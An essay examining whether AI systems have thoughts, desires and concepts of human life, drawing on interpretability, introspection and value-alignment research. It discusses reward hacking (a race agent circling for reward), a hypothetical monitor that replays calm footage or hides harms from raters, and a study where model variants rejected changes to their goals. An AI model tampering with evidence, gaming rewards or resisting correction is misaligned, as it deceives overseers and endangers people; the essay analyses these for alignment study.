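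Neel Nanda, who had worked on Othello-GPT, tried to repeat the experiments on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He reproduced several of the main findings, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. He thinks this may be because he made mistakes in his experiments or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. One possible explanation is that "France" and "Paris" have similar directions, so swapping the country partly swaps the capital too, even if the model did not reason from one to the other. In the Claude models, however, swaps of the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which this explanation does not easily account for. Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of working memory persuasive and has no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace.

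A harsher criticism comes from outside the invited group. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* objects to the method behind all the experiments and describes the J-space as an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". This is a real problem for using the J-space as a test of consciousness. If researchers choose states because they lead to reports, the agreement between those states and the reports is not independent evidence of experience. But the objection does little to weaken the findings on reasoning, because the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that exchanging "spider" for "ant" will change the answer from 8 to 6.

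### Planted concepts

A model may be unable to detect an internal state that it uses. Introspection means learning about one's own states from the inside rather than by observing one's own behaviour, and models often fail at it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

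Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, devised a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activity that goes with a concept and added it to a model's activations. He then told the model that he might have planted a thought and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a planted thought and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported one, so its successes weren't lucky guesses. It also sometimes reported a planted thought before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own text.

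Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test, and the model named the planted concept in most trials. However, they appear to have started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so it only had to say which one. The higher rate therefore measures whether a model can name a planted concept and doesn't show that models have become better at noticing one. The more informative finding is that concepts planted in the J-space were much easier to report than those planted outside it. Viswanath likewise reports that, in an informal rerun on Llama-70B, the model denied concepts planted outside the J-space even though they affected it.

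In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova doubts that language models can introspect at all. Her main example is an experiment in which Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had a model write a short text and then estimate its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. She compares this to asking someone to write a paragraph about elephants and then judge from it whether they were anxious. They might well be right, but they could judge a stranger's paragraph in the same way.

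Zakharova thinks this reveals a deeper problem, because a model that relies on text anyone could read has no guarantee that the states it reports are its own. People can mistake boredom for hunger, but someone who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder whether the hunger is somebody else's. She also argues that introspection takes time and so needs a subject who persists through it, whereas a chatbot has only a record of the conversation, which it reprocesses at every step. She adds that monitoring one's own states isn't enough, since a smart heating system does that too.

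Her point about public text is convincing for the temperature test but doesn't apply to Lindsey's experiment, where the evidence was inside the network. Her other objections do apply. Lindsey's prompt told the model that any planted thought would be its own, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would have known this without being told. The model might also be detecting a disturbance in its activity much as a heating system detects a cold room. But a failure to introspect would not show that a model has no thoughts. An animal could think there is food behind a rock without being able to think about that thought.

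### Passing thoughts and standing beliefs

The case for passing, or occurrent, thoughts therefore rests on experiments in which researchers change a step in a model's reasoning and the conclusion changes to match, not on what models say about themselves. This evidence is better than the evidence from truth probes, which left it unclear whether models have beliefs. A belief should persist when the wording changes, but a passing thought only has to affect the reasoning once. For example, a chatbot might think of the danger of shallow water while answering a parent's first question, but not when the parent objects.

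The experiments show less clearly what kind of thinking this is. Gottlieb and colleagues suspected that language models, if they think, do so only by association. A model might produce "6" simply because it associates that number with "ant" and "legs". The arithmetic is harder to explain by association, because each result depends on the one before and the model is unlikely to have memorised every combination. But Nanda could not reproduce the arithmetic result in Qwen. The lens's output is also only a list of active concepts, so it does not show whether a model is judging that a child is in danger or only wondering.

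## Desires, goals and the entity that has them

A chatbot could judge that a child is in danger and have no tendency to do anything about it. The argument against giving AI systems human values rests on the assumption that valuing lives requires a state that motivates action. Desire is the most familiar example of such a state.

Philosophers often distinguish desires from beliefs by their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, so someone who believes that the gate to a swimming pool is locked and finds it open should change the belief. With a desire, the world should change to match. If someone wants the gate locked and finds it open, nothing is wrong with the desire, and they have a reason to lock the gate. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists might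 contain the same words. But if the detective's list doesn't match what the man bought, the mistake is in the list, whereas if the shopping list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses definitions that fit this picture and are easy to apply to machines. Beliefs represent what things are like. Desires represent a target state, or rank possible states, or assign them numbers called utilities. Decision theorists combine the two to work out how good an action a is from the agent's point of view:

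value of a = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

The sum is over the possible outcomes s. P represents the agent's beliefs about what the action would lead to, and should change with new evidence. U represents how much the agent wants each outcome, and learning that an outcome is unlikely is no reason to want it less.

### From a thermostat to a language agent

Even a thermostat has a state with the direction of fit of a desire, because when its temperature reading differs from its setting, it changes the room rather than the setting. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains that Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple agent, but not to credit it with thoughts about rooms or boilers, since it can't distinguish them from other things. It would work the same way in a fish tank, so at most it believes that "the something is too something".

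In the 2018 post *RFC*, Worley, a writer on AI alignment, asked for comments on part of a draft paper. In the discussion under the post, Worley described a program that reads through a file and adds one to a counter for each letter "a". The counter should match the file, so it is more like a belief than a desire. Worley thought that the program had a purpose only in people's descriptions of it, and that it couldn't value anything because it couldn't understand its own purpose. This standard is too high, since a baby can want milk without understanding what hunger is for. A better reason to deny that the program wants anything is that it doesn't represent any outcome to bring about, and runs to the end of the file whatever the count is.

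Worley offered this program as a simpler example after a commenter raised a case from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. Some patterns of cells work as a computer, and others, called gliders, travel across the grid. The commenter imagined a computer made of cells that tests 10-by-10 starting patterns until it finds one that will produce exactly 100 gliders, then destroys itself and puts that pattern in its place. The commenter was willing to say that the computer "wants 100 gliders", but only as a convenient name for some mathematics. Worley objected that people can read a goal into a program that doesn't have one.

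The Game of Life computer represents a target and, unlike a thermostat, calculates what its action would lead to. But a thermostat keeps correcting for disturbances, such as an open window. The Game of Life computer acts once, and nothing is left to respond if the gliders fail to appear.

A chess program can look ahead and respond to whatever its opponent does. List still doesn't consider it an agent that makes choices, because one can describe its play equally well as following a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. He concedes that if stating the rule requires the program's objective, the description may not have eliminated the goal. Frankish, who adopts Dennett's intentional stance, ascribes to the program a single basic desire, to play chess.

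Whether a game-playing network has desires also depends on how engineers train it. Frankish imagines a network that has learned only to predict the next moves in millions of games between people. It should blunder in positions where most people blunder, while a network rewarded for winning should avoid the mistake. The two might choose the same move in most positions, but only the network trained to win would have anything like a desire to win. Othello-GPT learned to predict random legal moves, so its training did not favor developing such a desire.

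Language agents are much more flexible than any of these. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that stores goals, plans and observations as sentences and returns them to the model when it has to decide what to do. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that such agents have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a short biography and keeps a growing record of what it observes. The language model, GPT-3.5, rates these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise. One agent's biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans.

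### What theories of desire require

On the most popular account of desire, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner seems to meet this condition. Interpretationists can also attribute the desire to it, because it would be hard to explain why it had so many conversations on the same subject without the goal of a party.

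Representationalists also require an internal state with the right content and causal role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the sentences in the agent's files are such states, which would make its language of thought English. This is less convincing, because a sentence in a file may have only derived meaning, like a sentence in a diary. Showing that the agent itself represents the party would require looking at what the sentence does inside the language model.

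List gives a useful test of whether a state of this kind controls an action. It does if the agent wouldn't perform the action without the state, and with the state would still perform it in similar circumstances. For the party planner, researchers could delete the goal from its biography and see whether the invitations stop. They could then run it again keeping the goal but changing details such as the day or the guests, and see whether it still sends invitations.

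Some philosophers think that desire also involves feeling. On the hedonic theory, wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system without feelings has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely from duty, without any pleasure, and still want to do so. This is a good reason to doubt that every desire involves pleasure, although a defender of the hedonic theory might say that such a person acts without wanting to. Grzankowski and colleagues take a similar view to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, and include desires among the states that people can reasonably attribute to language models if they don't read too much into the word.

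Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious and find the evidence on action inconclusive. They think producing text gives a system enough ways to act, since a person who could act only through text could still have desires. They also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers to split some money and neither player gets anything if the responder refuses. ChatGPT running on GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. The GPT-4 version didn't change its offers, but as responder it tended to ask for less if it had already been the proposer. These adjustments might be part of a strategy, or they might come from associations between the two roles in what people write.

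Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they divide a large task into smaller ones and change their plans when something fails. Such an agent seems to want to meet the user's specification, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this goal comes from the user, and that many agents start each session with no memory of the last. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current alignment methods produce only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. Pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence what the agent does, with no clear order of priority. If so, its behaviour may come from these competing influences rather than from a coherent set of desires.

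The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their case on agents with stored goals, and doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent. Stored goals add some stability, but only a limited amount, because the files ensure that the model receives the same sentence about the party every day but don't ensure that it gives the sentence the same weight.

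### Borrowed goals

Suppose the manager of a swimming pool asks an AI agent to arrange lifeguards for the summer. The agent sets itself smaller goals, such as finding someone for Saturday mornings, and works on them for several days. A critic might argue that none of these goals is really the agent's:

1. An AI agent's sub-goals all serve a goal that a person gave it.
2. These sub-goals make sense only as part of that person's aims.
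3. A goal that makes sense only as part of someone else's aims is not one's own.
4. So an AI agent has no goals of its own, and to that extent no mind.

The argument applies to desires the same reasoning that the comparison with a book applies to words. List discusses Sven Nyholm's related view that when a machine seems to act on its own, it is better understood as collaborating with people who initiate, supervise and manage what it does.

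People didn't choose their basic aims either. They evolved hunger and concern for their children because ancestors with these desires left more descendants. Nobody concludes that a person's desire for lunch belongs to natural selection. However, the critic can reply that people couldn't have borrowed their aims from natural selection, because it has none.

Upbringing is a better comparison, because parents do have aims. They might encourage their daughter to love swimming because they want her to be safe near water, and the love of swimming would still be hers. List makes a similar point about free will. A judge who asks whether someone acted freely doesn't require them to have controlled everything that formed their character. List thinks freedom depends on whether the person can now choose between alternatives and act on their own beliefs and desires, and he sees no reason to demand more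 of a machine. He isn't troubled by agents that act only when someone prompts them, and compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

Premise 3 is therefore wrong if it is about where a goal came from, but the critic could ask instead how the goal works now. The daughter may go on wanting to swim after her parents lose interest or even forbid it, and she can weigh swimming against other things she wants. The pool manager can probably replace the agent's goal with a single sentence, and the agent may have no other goals that give it a reason to resist the change. This difference is real, but it is a matter of degree, and it would shrink if engineers built agents whose goals lasted longer and were harder to change.

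Premise 1 also has exceptions. The system that learned to collect its reward by going in circles instead of winning its race was pursuing something nobody had wanted. The critic can correctly reply that the designers had rewarded the wrong thing, but if the system had a goal at all, that goal can't be understood as part of their aims.

Frankish has a different reason for denying that chatbots want what they seem to want. On Dennett's approach, one should ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People want to inform and warn each other because they are social animals that depend on cooperation. A language model doesn't have to keep itself alive and gains nothing by informing anyone. Frankish therefore concludes that it has only one basic desire, to play what he calls the "chat game". A player receives text from an unknown source and must give informative, truthful,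 relevant and clear replies, unless instructions change the rules, for example by asking for fiction or verse. In a test, ChatGPT gave consistent answers to questions that depended on Balzac having married in Berdychiv. Frankish accepts that it believed this and said so because that was a good move in the game.

If he is right, a chatbot that tells someone to pull a child out of a pond isn't trying to save the child, or even to advise the user. But he can't hold that desire requires needs, since he allows that a chess program wants to play chess although it needs nothing. His case therefore depends on the argument that one desire is enough to predict what a chatbot says, so there is no reason to ascribe more.

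This works less well for agents that do more than chat. Frankish explains that we ascribe many desires to people because what they say is connected with much else that they do. The same is true of a coding agent that says it will fix a bug, then opens the file, changes it and runs the tests. We can predict all this more easily if we suppose that the agent wants the program to work, or at least wants the tests to pass. Frankish could reply that the agent is only playing a longer game. But the more kinds of action the game includes, the less difference there is between wanting to play it and wanting the things that count as good moves.

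### The network, the conversation and the character

A human desire belongs to someone with one body, one memory and, for the most part, one character. In AI systems, by contrast, thousands of conversations can run on the same trained network at once, and a single conversation can include several characters. If a chatbot appears to want a child to be safe, the desire might belong to the network, to the conversation or to the character that is speaking. The answer affects where engineers would have to instil values.

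The trained network is the obvious candidate, because it is what engineers train. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that it has desires of its own. People with many different beliefs and desires wrote the text on which the network was trained, and the text it has received so far indicates what kind of author is likely to be writing. In simplified form:

P(next words | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next words | author, text so far)

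The sum is over possible kinds of author. At the start, the network doesn't assign most of the probability to any one kind, but after a few lines of a pirate story, it assigns most of it to authors who write like pirates. It can then produce text that expresses a desire for gold, even if the network has no lasting desire for it.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that chatbots are therefore best understood as playing roles. One of their examples is twenty questions. An honest player chooses an object at the start, but a chatbot may say it has chosen one when it hasn't. If the user gives up and then regenerates the chatbot's final reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Shanahan has since considered future robots that role-play in this way, and finds the case hardest when a system plays a whole distribution of characters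 at once. However, a model that writes down an object in its chain of thought before the first question has a recorded choice to stay consistent with, much like the party planner with its stored goal.

If values have to belong to the network, engineers must build them into the weights so that they persist whichever character the network is writing. This is difficult because the same network has to be able to write a murderer's lines in a thriller. An author can write those lines without wanting anyone dead, but the author has desires separate from the characters' desires, and it is unclear whether the network does.

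In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers suggests that people are talking to a virtual entity that exists as long as the conversation's memory continues. He calls it a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning roughly that people can interpret its behaviour as they would a believer's, whether or not it has a mind. He rejects the idea that it is the model in the abstract or a particular piece of hardware. Hardware is a poor candidate because, as *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?* explains, language models run on computers spread across the cloud rather than on one self-contained machine. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that this account concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out experience. The omission matters for whether the entity feels anything, but less for whether it wants anything, unless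 the hedonic theory of desire is correct.

On this view, training can't give values to the thing that has the desires, because that thing doesn't exist until a conversation starts. Training can only make it likely that each new conversation will produce a quasi-agent with good values. Engineers would also have to consider everything else that enters the conversation, including the developer's instructions, stored memories and the user's messages, because a quasi-agent that starts out wanting to keep people safe might want something else a hundred messages later.

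The desires might also belong to the character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) contrasts the view that such characters are illusions with a realist view, on which they exist, have beliefs and desires, and persist because their earlier mental states cause later ones. The paper itself claims only that treating a character as though it had a mind can be a good way to predict a conversation. It also holds that a character isn't part of any one language model, because the user helps to sustain it and several models can take turns producing it. If so, a company could train good values into its own model and still not control what a character wants, since the user might have shaped the character or moved it to another company's model.

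The comparison with fiction creates a difficulty for realists. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that a marionette could have a mind, however lifelike its movements, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain it. They say the same about characters in a novel whose author works out what each of them would do. By this standard, a chatbot's character has desires of its own only if nothing else in the system works out what the character would do and makes it act that way. If the network does that, the character is a puppet and any desires belong to the network. The agent that arranges lifeguards meets this standard more easily, because the pool manager doesn't decide each of its steps.

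The most important character is the helpful assistant that companies train their chatbots to answer as, and it may be just another role. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested how the assistant relates to other roles in a Gemma model, using a feature found with a sparse autoencoder. The researchers asked the model for its name, and also had it play Lyra, an elven archivist. When they strengthened the feature, the assistant said it couldn't provide a name, and the model described Lyra from the outside instead of speaking as her. When they pushed the feature the other way, the model introduced itself as Gemma in the first case and as Lyra in the second. The same mechanism therefore seems to affect both roles, as one would expect if the assistant is also a character. But some of the replies were repetitive or confused, so the intervention may just have disrupted the model.

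If the assistant is the one with desires, engineers should give values to the assistant and make sure the network keeps playing it. The second task matters as much as the first, because the assistant's concern for human life gives no protection once a user has gotten the network to play a different character.

Engineers can also influence which of these things the assistant identifies with. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compared variants of five models, each identifying with its weights, a running instance, or an agent that included its tools. The variants that identified with a running instance rejected a change to the instance in 22 to 95 per cent of responses, depending on the model, while those that identified with their weights did so in 0 to 28 per cent. In all five models, the instance variant was also more likely than the weights variant to reject a change to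 its goals. The models' answers may not match what they would do. They are also poor evidence of which entity has the desires, since they depend so heavily on the self-description the researchers chose. But if models act in line with their answers, telling an assistant what it is could affect how readily it lets people correct its values.

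## The concept of a human life

An AI agent could have a lasting desire of its own and still fail to value human lives, because the desire might be about something else. Suppose the manager of a swimming pool installs a system that watches the water through cameras, sounds an alarm when someone is in trouble and writes a daily log. The system learned from old footage and from the manager's ratings of its decisions. During training, the swimmers were safe whenever the screen looked calm, the log read "no lives lost" and the manager gave a good rating. A system that wanted the calm screen, the words in the log or the rating would have behaved the same way as one that wanted the swimmers to be safe, though the manager would probably say that the installed system wants to keep swimmers alive.

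### Aims about people and aims about evidence

The difference would show if a fault made the screen repeat last week's footage of a quiet afternoon while a child was drowning. The log would record no emergency, and the manager, watching the same screen, would be satisfied. A system that wants a calm screen would have what it wants, but one that wants the swimmers to be safe would not. If the second system suspected a fault, it would try to find out what was happening in the water.

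A system can have an aim that concerns people only if it represents them separately from the evidence for them. It must be able to represent that a child is in the water even when the screen shows an empty lane, or that nobody is there even when the screen shows a child. Its representation of the child must also affect what it does. Researchers could test this much as they tested Othello-GPT, by editing the system's representation of the child, leaving its representation of the screen alone, and checking whether the system sounds the alarm.

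All agents, including people, have to rely on their own picture of the world, but they can differ in which part of that picture they use to judge a plan. If an agent considers playing the old footage on purpose, its model of the world predicts that the screen will look calm and that the child will still be under water. An agent that judges plans by the predicted screen will favour this one, while an agent that judges them by what will happen to the child will reject it. The second agent's aim is about the child, even though it relies on its own model throughout.

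Aiming at approval goes wrong in a similar way. *The Pointers Problem*, a post on AI alignment, imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of these worlds a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures, and so ranks that world about as high as one without a genocide, although they would much prefer the latter. In symbols, people care about U(s), where s is the actual state of the world, but a rater can report only

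E[U(s) | what the rater has seen]

which is an estimate of U(s). A system that learns to raise the estimate can do so by improving people's lives or by keeping bad things out of sight. *The pointers problem distilled* describes the result as a world where suffering is acceptable as long as people can't see it. It adds that some of what people care about is impossible to observe, such as how happy someone else feels, so showing raters more pictures would not completely solve the problem.

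Engineers might try to avoid raters by finding the right concept inside a network and attaching a high value to it. Suppose they play videos to the network, record its activity whenever a character says "human flourishing", and make the network favour plans that produce this activity. The activity might represent human flourishing, somebody saying the words, or somebody saying them in a video. In the last case, the network could achieve its aim by making videos. The engineers could check whether the same activity occurs when people are doing well and nobody mentions it, but they can rule out only the alternatives they think of.

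### Hard cases

Some cases are hard to classify as a human life or not, even when people agree on the facts. A brain-dead patient has permanently lost all brain function, but a ventilator supplies oxygen, so the heart beats and the skin is warm. Many countries legally count the patient as dead, but some religious communities do not. A human embryo a few days old is alive and belongs to the human species, but it has no brain, and people disagree about whether destroying it is like killing a person. An emulated brain would be a computer program that reproduces a particular woman's brain closely enough to remember and plan as she did. Nobody has built one, but it would have her memories without a living body.

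These cases are hard partly because "a human life" can mean a living organism of a certain species or the life that somebody leads, with its memories, attachments and plans. At the pool the two always occur together, so a system can't learn from footage of swimmers which meaning its aim involves. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) discusses a classic version of this problem from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's existence, and each translation fits everything the linguist can observe.

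A system can have the concept of a human life without having an answer to every hard case. Many people who value human lives are unsure whether an embryo is one. But they reliably recognise ordinary cases, including people who are asleep or out of sight, and they notice when a case is not ordinary. A pool-monitoring system that confidently classed every motionless swimmer as dead would lack this ability.

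### What it takes to share a concept

Having a concept involves more than being able to represent something. Gareth Evans held that a thinker must also be able to recombine concepts freely. For example, anyone who can think that the child is in the water and the ball is on the steps can also think that the ball is in the water and the child is on the steps. Chatbots easily write all four sentences. To show that it has the corresponding thoughts, a chatbot would also have to use them, for instance by recommending a rescue only when the child is in the water.

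Two people can share a concept even if one of them understands it poorly. Tyler Burge described a patient who believes that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is wrong, but his belief is still about arthritis. He shares his doctor's concept because he uses the word as part of a community and would accept correction from those who know more. A medical chatbot that has never felt pain might share the concept of a headache in the same way, if its job depends on whether users have headaches and it adjusts its use of the word when experts correct it. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* disagrees, arguing that language models lack the intentions that meaning requires and that deferring to others can't replace those intentions.

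Even if the chatbot shares our concepts in this sense, it may not apply them safely. Burge's patient might ask for the wrong treatment, and a chatbot might share the concept of a human life but often fail to recognise that an unconscious swimmer is alive. Its willingness to accept correction would help only if it could tell good corrections from bad ones, which a chatbot that gives way whenever a user objects can't do.

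### Learning what people value

Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. They compare a young child and an adult dividing up some juice. The child thinks a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each, so the two may disagree about what is fair. One of their AI examples is a program that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its pictures. Another is a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian because, in their account, it did not understand that people cross roads away from crosswalks. The car could protect only the people it recognised as pedestrians, however highly its designers valued pedestrians' lives.

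The claim is easiest to study where a program has to learn someone's values by watching them. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, examine inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards a person is pursuing from what the person does. If ζ is the path someone takes and R is a possible set of rewards, the observer computes

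P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

To work out P(ζ | R), the standard method assumes that the person knows how the world works and plans fairly well.

Their example is Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she could reach through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to infer her rewards together with her construal T̃, which is her own simplified picture of what each action leads to:

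P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Rane and colleagues also state how much an observer could lose by ignoring the construal. If T describes what actions really lead to, the gap in performance between the two methods is at most

γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here |R|max is the size of the largest reward, and the last term is the greatest difference between the true probabilities and those Alice plans with. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. When γ is 0.9, the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, and when γ is 0.99 it is 9,900, so the possible loss grows quickly as later rewards count more. The formula gives only an upper limit, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

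To find out whether the mistake occurs in practice, they simulated people walking through three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some obstacles had notches that people could walk through, but some simulated walkers treated these obstacles as solid. In the hardest case, a walker preferred pink but ignored the notches, so she saw a route to the pink goal in only one maze and went to the yellow one in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred that she preferred yellow, whereas the method that also inferred her construal identified her preference correctly.

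When 100 people watched the same paths, 70 per cent judged the walker's preference correctly in the hardest case, and 98 or 99 per cent did so in each of the three easier ones. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of the method that included construals and at 0.76 with those of the standard method. This comparison is weak evidence because each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

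The same mistake could distort what a system learns about the value of lives. Drowning is often silent, so a father might keep reading while his daughter struggles a few metres away. An observer that assumed he knew she was drowning would infer that he cared more about his book than about her.

But the experiment doesn't quite show that an observer must share people's concepts. The successful observer represents the notches as passable and infers that this walker doesn't. It represents her picture of the maze without adopting it. A system could therefore learn people's values by representing their concepts while using different ones itself. The researchers also made the task easier by building in the one feature that walkers might overlook. They acknowledge that there are countless such features outside a maze.

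Concepts also affect how a system generalises what it has learned about values. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) reports a study using 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were to each other. Similarity scores also came from comparing embeddings from 16 models and from asking four versions of GPT.

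They then gave one model's similarity scores to a simple learning program, which chose actions and received rewards based on the human ratings. In their theoretical analysis, such a learner predicts the ratings of new actions as

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y contains the ratings it already has, K contains the similarities among the actions it has ratings for, and K* contains the similarities between those actions and the new ones. For example, a robot that gets a low rating for stealing sweets might avoid other harmful actions without having to try them first, but only if it represents them as similar to stealing.

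The program learned about 25 of the actions over 1,000 rounds and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The more human-like its similarity scores were, the better its choices and the fewer immoral actions it took, both during learning and afterwards. Wynn and colleagues found similar results for ratings of other values, including honesty and fairness. The exception was ratings of an action's difficulty, for which human-like scores made no significant difference to choices among new actions, perhaps because people find different things difficult. In simulations, a program with badly distorted similarity scores did worse than a standard method that didn't use them.

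Errors in K* also did more damage than errors in K. This matters for hard cases, because a system that has learned to protect unconscious swimmers may or may not treat a patient on a ventilator as similar. The study doesn't show how language models would handle such a patient. Its learners were much simpler than chatbots, and its ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

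Language models may already represent ordinary concepts much as people do. Qiu (2025) found that models could infer concepts from definitions, and that the resulting representations predicted human judgements and matched patterns of brain activity. But this general match doesn't show how a model applies the concept of a person in unusual cases. To test this, researchers could find the activity inside a model that accompanies descriptions of living people, check whether it also occurs for unconscious people but not for mannequins, and edit it to see whether the model's advice changes. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a preprint, points out that people have asked similar questions about animals and infants.

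### When the picture of the world changes

An agent might have the right goal and then lose it by learning more. Its goal refers to things in its model of the world, and if the agent replaces that model, the new one may not contain those things. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists and how it behaves. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows which states satisfy its goal. An agent that wants to keep people alive could have the same problem if its new model described only particles.

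Programmers could avoid such crises by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about what the agent does to the world, and an agent that pursues a signal may tamper with it, as when a pool system replays old footage. He proposes translating the goal instead. Suppose U assigns a value to every state in the old model O₀. If φ is a translation from the new model O₁ to the old one, the agent's new goal is

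U ∘ φ

For each state in the new model, φ gives the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to. The value of the new state is the average of the old states' values, weighted by these probabilities.

The translation should let each model stand in for the other as well as possible. Let T₀ and T₁ give the probabilities of moving between states after an action in the old and new models. A good translation makes

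φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁

so that if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts what an action will do there and translates the result back, it gets nearly the same prediction as the new model gives. Here φ⁻¹ is a second translation, from old to new, which need not exactly reverse the first. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures the mismatches with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and looks for the translations that make the total smallest.

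He tried this with an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It discovers that there are actually five cells. The best translation matched each end with the same end of the old corridor and divided the new middle cell almost equally between the old second and third cells. The translated goal gave the right end a value of 1 and every other cell 0, as one would hope. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell, the same translation would have given the new middle cell about half the full value, just because of its position.

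An emulated brain could be in a similar position to the middle cell. If it resembled a living person in some ways and a computer program in others, the translation might count it as half a human life, regardless of how people valued emulations. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values. People seem to manage some of these changes easily. Biologists once explained life by a special vital force, and when they gave up this idea, few people concluded that human lives no longer mattered.

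### Whether concepts can come before values

*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that people's values affect how they extend their concepts. It responds to a proposal for training a system to answer only factual questions about the results of a plan, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal. People would then use their own values to decide whether to go ahead, so the system would need to learn their concepts but not their values. The objection runs roughly as follows:

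1. The training questions cover a limited range of situations.
2. In situations that are strange enough, people revise their concepts.
3. How they revise them depends partly on what they value.
4. The training questions leave out what people value.
5. So the system can't reliably predict how people would apply their concepts in very strange situations.

The history of brain death fits the third premise. Before ventilators, patients whose brains stopped working soon stopped breathing, and their hearts stopped too, so doctors rarely had to choose between the brain and the heart as a sign of life. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a new criterion for death based on the brain. Its stated reasons included the burden on families and hospitals, and controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. A system that knew the medical facts but not what people cared about would have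 had trouble predicting this change.

Not every new case depends on values. People who discover that the pool's screen is showing old footage don't need their values to conclude that it isn't evidence of what is happening in the water. The post gives no proof of its central claim, but the claim is plausible for embryos and emulations, and it complicates the idea that concepts must come first. Rane and colleagues are right that a system needs some grasp of what people are before it can learn to value them, but it may need some of people's values before it can extend that concept as they would. A system could still alternate between learning concepts and learning values. Children recognise people and care about them long before they have a view about embryos. A system could also ask people what to do in an unfamiliar case, as long as it notices that the case is unfamiliar.

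### Alien concepts

An AI system might also have concepts that people lack. Cappelen and Dever call this "alien content", and warn that a system could use English words to express something no English speaker means by them. They discuss a 2023 study in which Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe what activates individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, an earlier language model. One neuron seemed associated with "truth, skin, or sun", and most of the descriptions explained little of a neuron's behaviour. Cappelen and Dever don't treat this as proof of alien content. A single neuron often helps to represent several familiar things, so looking at neurons one by one may make a network seem stranger than it is. Many of the features that sparse autoencoders find, by contrast, are easy to recognise.

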